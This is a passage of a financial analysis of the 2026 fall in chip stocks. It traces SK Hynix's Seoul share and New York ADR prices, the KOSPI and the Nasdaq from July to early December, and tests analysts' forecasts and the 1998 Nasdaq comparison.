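Forced sales added to the fall. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more money when a borrower's investments lose value. The fund had invested in the flash-memory maker Sandisk, whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year and then lost nearly half their value in July.

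Suppose a fund buys $200 of shares with $100 of its own money and $100 of borrowed money, and its lender requires at least half of the holding to be the fund's own money. If the shares fall 30%, the holding is worth $140, of which only $40 belongs to the fund. To get back to half, the fund must sell $60 of shares and repay $60 of the loan, whatever it thinks of the companies. Its selling can push prices down further and cause more margin calls.

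The companies in the chip index lost $2.2 trillion of market value in July. One fund's sales of a few billion dollars may have sharply lowered the prices of particular shares, but they can't explain most of the loss. The same fund had earlier shown interest in buying SK Hynix's ADRs.

The losses varied greatly by company. Intel's shares fell 35% and Micron's 29%, while TSMC's ADR fell 15% even though the company had raised its revenue and spending forecasts mid-month. Nvidia and Broadcom ended July higher, so investors were not abandoning every company that sold AI chips, and the fall could still be seen as a correction in shares that had risen too fast.

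Many small investors took that view. They put a record $12 billion into exchange-traded chip funds in the last week of July, nearly half as much as SK Hynix had raised. The sale had not left these investors without money for chip shares.

The chip index rebounded 8.3% in the last two trading days of July. In Seoul, SK Hynix rose 29.95% on 31 July to 1,718,000 won. The Korean exchange doesn't let a share move more than 30% in a day. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 17년 만에 장중 상한가⋯반도체주 동반 급등*, noted that this was the first time SK Hynix had risen by the daily limit since January 2009, when the limit was 15%. The share was still at the limit when the market closed, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] SK하이닉스, 사상 첫 상한가로 마감…170만선 회복*.

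Kwon attributed the jump to a rally in American chip shares, more than 7 trillion won of foreign purchases in the Korean market, and short sellers who had to buy back shares they had borrowed and sold. The day before, SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had also bought 3,620 SK Hynix shares for about 4.9 billion won. That was far too little to move the share price directly, though it may have reassured other investors.

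A company's prospects rarely improve by 30% overnight, so the size of the rebound suggests that forced selling, including the unwinding of leveraged single-stock funds, had pushed the price well below what many investors were willing to pay.

### A record in New York but not in Seoul

The ADR rose from $143.58 at the end of July to $161.62 at the end of August and $184.16 at the end of September, according to Upstox's *SK hynix Inc. Share Price*. On 9 September it closed at $198.63, 33% above the issue price. Financial News' *SK hynix ADR Surges 7%... Highest Price Since Listing* (2026) attributed that day's gain mainly to expectations that the memory shortage would last, after UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri predicted continued shortages of both DRAM and NAND.

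24/7 Wall St.'s *SK Hynix Clears a New 52-Week High at $198.63* (2026) gives the wrong date for the ADR's low. It puts the ADR 57% above a "late-April low" of $126.79, but the ADR did not begin trading until July, and the price history in UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* shows $126.79 on 29 July. The September price of $198.63 matches the daily prices in YCharts' *SK hynix, Inc. (SKHY)*, which also show an intraday high of $199.86 that day.

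The ADR came close to its record again on 2 October, when it closed at $195.13, according to Google Finance's *SK Hynix Inc*. Later in the autumn it fell below $120 without having passed the September high, according to SoFi's *SK hynix Inc*, an undated price page that also gives a low of $101.91.

The Seoul share stayed below its June high in September. 서울신문's *개미들 ‘6조’ 팔고 떠난 SK하이닉스…외국인 태우고 187만원 넘었다 [나만없어]* (2026) reported that it was trading just above 1.87 million won on the day the ADR set its record, as foreign investors and institutions bought shares that small Korean investors were selling. *SK Hynix-Aktie mit +51%* (2026) put it at about 1,875,000 won around 21 September. That was 35% below the June peak and 14% below the close on listing day.

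The ADR could set a record only because its premium had grown again. It reached its highest close on 9 September, when the Seoul stock behind each ADR was worth $124 to $140, less than the $149 issue price. Buyers paid a premium of 42% to 60%. These ranges cover exchange rates between about 1,509 won to the dollar, the rate on listing day, and 1,338 won, the rate in mid-November.

이데일리's *미장 하이닉스 VS 국장 하이닉스…승자는 누구[종목e슈]* (2026) reported on 18 September that the gap between the prices of SK Hynix's ADR and its Seoul shares was widening to record levels. It attributed this to investors who were tired of the Korean market's violent swings and were moving to New York, where trading seemed calmer. The ADR is therefore a poor guide to whether SK Hynix had peaked, since its price also reflected how much extra investors would pay to avoid the Korean market.

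The chip index rose about 12% over August and September, to 12,628.62, which recovered less than half of its July loss and left it 14% below its record. On 6 October, an American fund that tracks a similar index was about 10% below its high. A headline of 22 September in 每日经济新闻's *SK海力士股价下跌4%，报187.560美元/股，总市值报1.37万亿美元* (2026) reports a new record for the Nasdaq Composite, which reached a higher one in October without chip shares leading the broad market.

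### Oil, interest rates and the October fall

Chip shares began falling again on 7 October. The chip index fell for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing run since 2008, and dropped 3.8% on the last day, 16 October. Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value that day.

Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*, attributed the fall to oil prices, interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. American crude had passed $101 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5.10%. Expensive oil raises inflation and makes another rate increase more likely. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect years from now, which hurts fast-growing companies most.

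The third cause was closer to the question investors had asked in July. Sebastian Raedler, a strategist at Bank of America, said analysts now expected hyperscalers to spend $1 trillion, about three times the $330 billion they had forecast in early 2025. He warned that investment booms of this size had usually disappointed investors, even when the technology succeeded.

Investors showed little sign of panic. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, stood at 16.46 on 15 October, below the 20 that many investors associate with fear. Nvidia lost only 1.4% on 16 October, while AMD and Micron each lost nearly 6%.

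Good results didn't end the decline. SK Hynix reported its record third-quarter profit on 28 October, and the ADR rose 12% to $162.81 during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股存储芯片股集体走强 SK海力士股价涨幅扩大至12%* (2026). The ADR ended October at $149.01, one cent above the issue price. The chip index lost 15.4% that month.

### November and the first days of December

The selling spread to the broad market on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, what returns they would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

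By mid-November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the company, and the board had reportedly ruled out bringing him back. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months*, reported on 17 November that investors feared Nvidia would invest less in the AI industry without him. New US export controls, meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries, added to the worry. The KOSPI closed at 4,968.48 that day.

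On Friday 20 November the chip index fell 10.73%. Nvidia, Micron, Sandisk, AMD and Broadcom each lost more than 10%. On Monday the KOSPI fell to 4,708.54, its lowest close since January, and SK Hynix's Seoul share closed at 1,085,000 won, almost exactly half its price on listing day.

The chip index fell 11.7% in November, despite rising 2.7% on the last day. It lost a quarter of its value over October and November combined. It had not fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008.

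The companies that fell most in November were different from those in July. Nvidia, which had risen in July, lost 25%, its worst month since April 2022. Marvell, which makes networking chips for AI data centers, lost 26%. Some of Nvidia's fall came from uncertainty over its leadership, so doubts about AI don't explain all of it. Even so, investors could no longer explain the losses as a problem limited to memory makers and a few overextended funds.

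Korea's market fell much further than others. Lee (2026) reported in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans* that by 20 November the KOSPI was 46.6% below its peak, compared with 27.7% for the main indexes of both Taiwan and Japan and 18.1% for the Nasdaq. Samsung and SK Hynix still made up nearly half of the KOSPI, even after losing so much value.

Foreign investors had sold a net 55 trillion won of KOSPI shares since September, more than the 40 trillion won that SK Hynix raised in New York. Every share sold had a buyer, so the total alone doesn't explain the fall, but the buyers demanded steadily lower prices. David Chung, who runs the Korean investment adviser Redpoint Partners, estimated that a government stabilization fund, the national pension fund and SK Hynix's own buybacks could together buy at most 31 to 35 trillion won of shares, though he said none of this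 was certain.

Chung also pointed to rising yields on American technology companies' bonds as a sign of growing doubt that AI investment would pay off. Anna Wu, founder of the Australian firm Floodlines Research, thought investors should watch American chip shares for a recovery, because memory makers and the KOSPI would follow them.

Kim Jin-wook, Citi's chief Korea economist, estimated that Korean households could lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of 2026. He thought these losses could cut household spending by 8.4 trillion won, about as much as raising interest rates by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points would.

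AI shares then recovered around the world, and the KOSPI rose for six trading days from 26 November. Foreign investors bought a net 6.7 trillion won of Korean shares over the last five of those days. The recovery ended on 4 December with the report that OpenAI's revenue was below its target. The KOSPI had been up almost 3% that morning but closed down 5%. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities told The Korea Herald that investors were also taking profits after the rally (*Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak*, 2026).

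### From listing day to 4 December

SK Hynix's Seoul share closed on 4 December about 43% below its price on listing day. The ADR had lost only half as much:

| | 10 July | 4 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | about 7,476 | 5,241.55 | −30% |
| Seoul share, won | 2,180,000 | 1,253,000 | −43% |
| Seoul stock behind one ADR | $144.50 | about $95 | −34% |
| ADR | $168.01 | $132.32 | −21% |
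| ADR premium | 16% | about 40% | |

Part of the difference came from the won, which had strengthened from about 1,509 to 1,323 per dollar, so foreign shareholders in Seoul lost less in dollars than Koreans did in won. The rest of the difference came from the premium.

On 4 December, investors who had bought in the July sale at $149 were down 11%, using the price from Trading Economics. They had paid a premium of about 3% over the Seoul share and could now sell at a premium of about 40%. Without any premium, and with the Seoul share price unchanged, their loss would have been 36%. The exact premium is uncertain because New York closes many hours after Seoul, but both prices had fallen about 6% that day, and a difference of a few percentage points in the premium would not change the 36% figure much.

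### Did the listing mark the top?

None of these prices peaked on 10 July itself. The chip index, the KOSPI and the Seoul share had peaked 18 days earlier. The ADR reached its highest close two months after 10 July, and the Nasdaq reached its highest about three months after.

An investor deciding whether to sell doesn't need to know the exact day of the peak, though. Someone who treated the listing as a warning and sold SK Hynix in Seoul at the close on the listing day avoided a 43% loss, and selling a KOSPI fund then avoided a 30% loss. For the chip index, 10 July was also a good time to sell. The index stood at about 10,400 just before its rebound at the end of July, and by 30 November it had fallen about 9% from that level.

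The warning was less useful for the Nasdaq. Anyone who sold a Nasdaq fund on 10 July missed its record highs in September and October. Investors who bought the ADR at its first close could also have made 18% by selling at the peak on 9 September, although very few people sell at the peak.

As of early December, the answer to Roth Capital's question depends on which shares are measured. The sale came close to the peak for memory and chip shares, but about three months before the peak for the broad American market. Both findings could still change. For example, if the chip index closes above 14,634.72, June will no longer be its peak.

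The dates also make it unlikely that the sale caused the June peak, since investors did not pay for the shares until July and news of the plan had, if anything, lifted Korean shares. However, Lee linked SK Hynix's 15% fall on 13 July to fading enthusiasm about the listing and fear that the AI boom was near its peak. Reporters blamed the much larger losses of October and November on oil, interest rates, Nvidia and doubts about AI spending.

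### What the 1998 comparison would require

In 1998 the Nasdaq peaked on 20 July, fell 30% by early October and was back above its July level by 9 December, 142 days after the peak. On the same schedule, the chip index, which peaked on 22 June 2026, would have regained its record by 11 November. On 30 November it was still 35.5% below that record.

If the comparison is matched by calendar date instead, the deadline is 9 December 2026, and the index would have to rise 55% in nine days to meet it. Even in the rapid recovery of 1998, the Nasdaq took two months to rise 44% from its October low. The comparison had therefore failed on timing for chip shares by the end of November.

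To complete the pattern, the chip index would also have to reach about 2.5 times its June record by March 2028, as the Nasdaq did between July 1998 and March 2000. It would have to rise to about 37,000, almost four times its 30 November close, in a little over 15 months. The only precedent for such a rise is the Nasdaq's 3.5-fold gain in the 17 months after its October 1998 low.

So far, the chip index looks more like the Nasdaq of 2000, which fell sharply in the spring, recovered part of the loss in the summer and then fell further. The resemblance is weak evidence of another collapse, because many ordinary bear markets also include a failed recovery.

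João Torres of BNP Paribas was writing about AI shares in general, so the Nasdaq is a fairer test of his view that the boom would continue. Its records in September and October support him against people who thought in July that the boom was over. But the Nasdaq then lost 18% by 20 November, the reverse of the order in 1998, when the sharp fall came before the new highs.

Someone who still believes in the comparison could match October 2026 with July 1998. On that schedule, the Nasdaq would regain its record by about March 2027, which would take a 14% rise from its level on 4 December, and reach its final peak around June 2028. The forecast is reasonable to watch, but it deserves less trust than one made in advance because it changes the starting date after the prices are known. If the Nasdaq is still below its October record in summer 2027, the revised comparison will have failed too.

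### Other forecasts from July and August

Vivek Arya and Ed Yardeni saw July's fall as a reset that had made sound companies cheaper, and Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley said in August that the worst was nearly over. Prices were consistent with these views for about two months, but by 30 November the chip index was 16% below its level at the end of July. SK Hynix's share price in Seoul was lower on 4 December than at its close of about 1,322,000 won on 30 July, the day before it rose by the daily limit.

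Profits kept growing through the autumn, and falling prices don't prove that the companies were unsound. Anyone who bought in August because the worst seemed to be over had lost money by December, unless they sold during the recovery.

Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer of the American firm ValueWorks, came closer to predicting what happened. He said at the start of August that a strong rebound in chip shares would not surprise him, but that they were unlikely to lead the next stage of the bull market because chipmakers' profit margins were too far above their historical levels to last. The index did rebound, and the Nasdaq then set records without it. His prediction about margins remains untested, because SK Hynix's were still rising in the third quarter.

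BNP Paribas's Bubble Indicator pointed to possible gains in the near term and weaker returns over six to twelve months. The Nasdaq rose until October and then fell, which fits that forecast so far. The six-month period ends on 10 January 2027 and the twelve-month period in July 2027.

Bank of America's December 2025 warning about the KOSPI looks better than it did in the summer, but on 4 December the index was still about 25% higher than when the bank's indicator flagged it.
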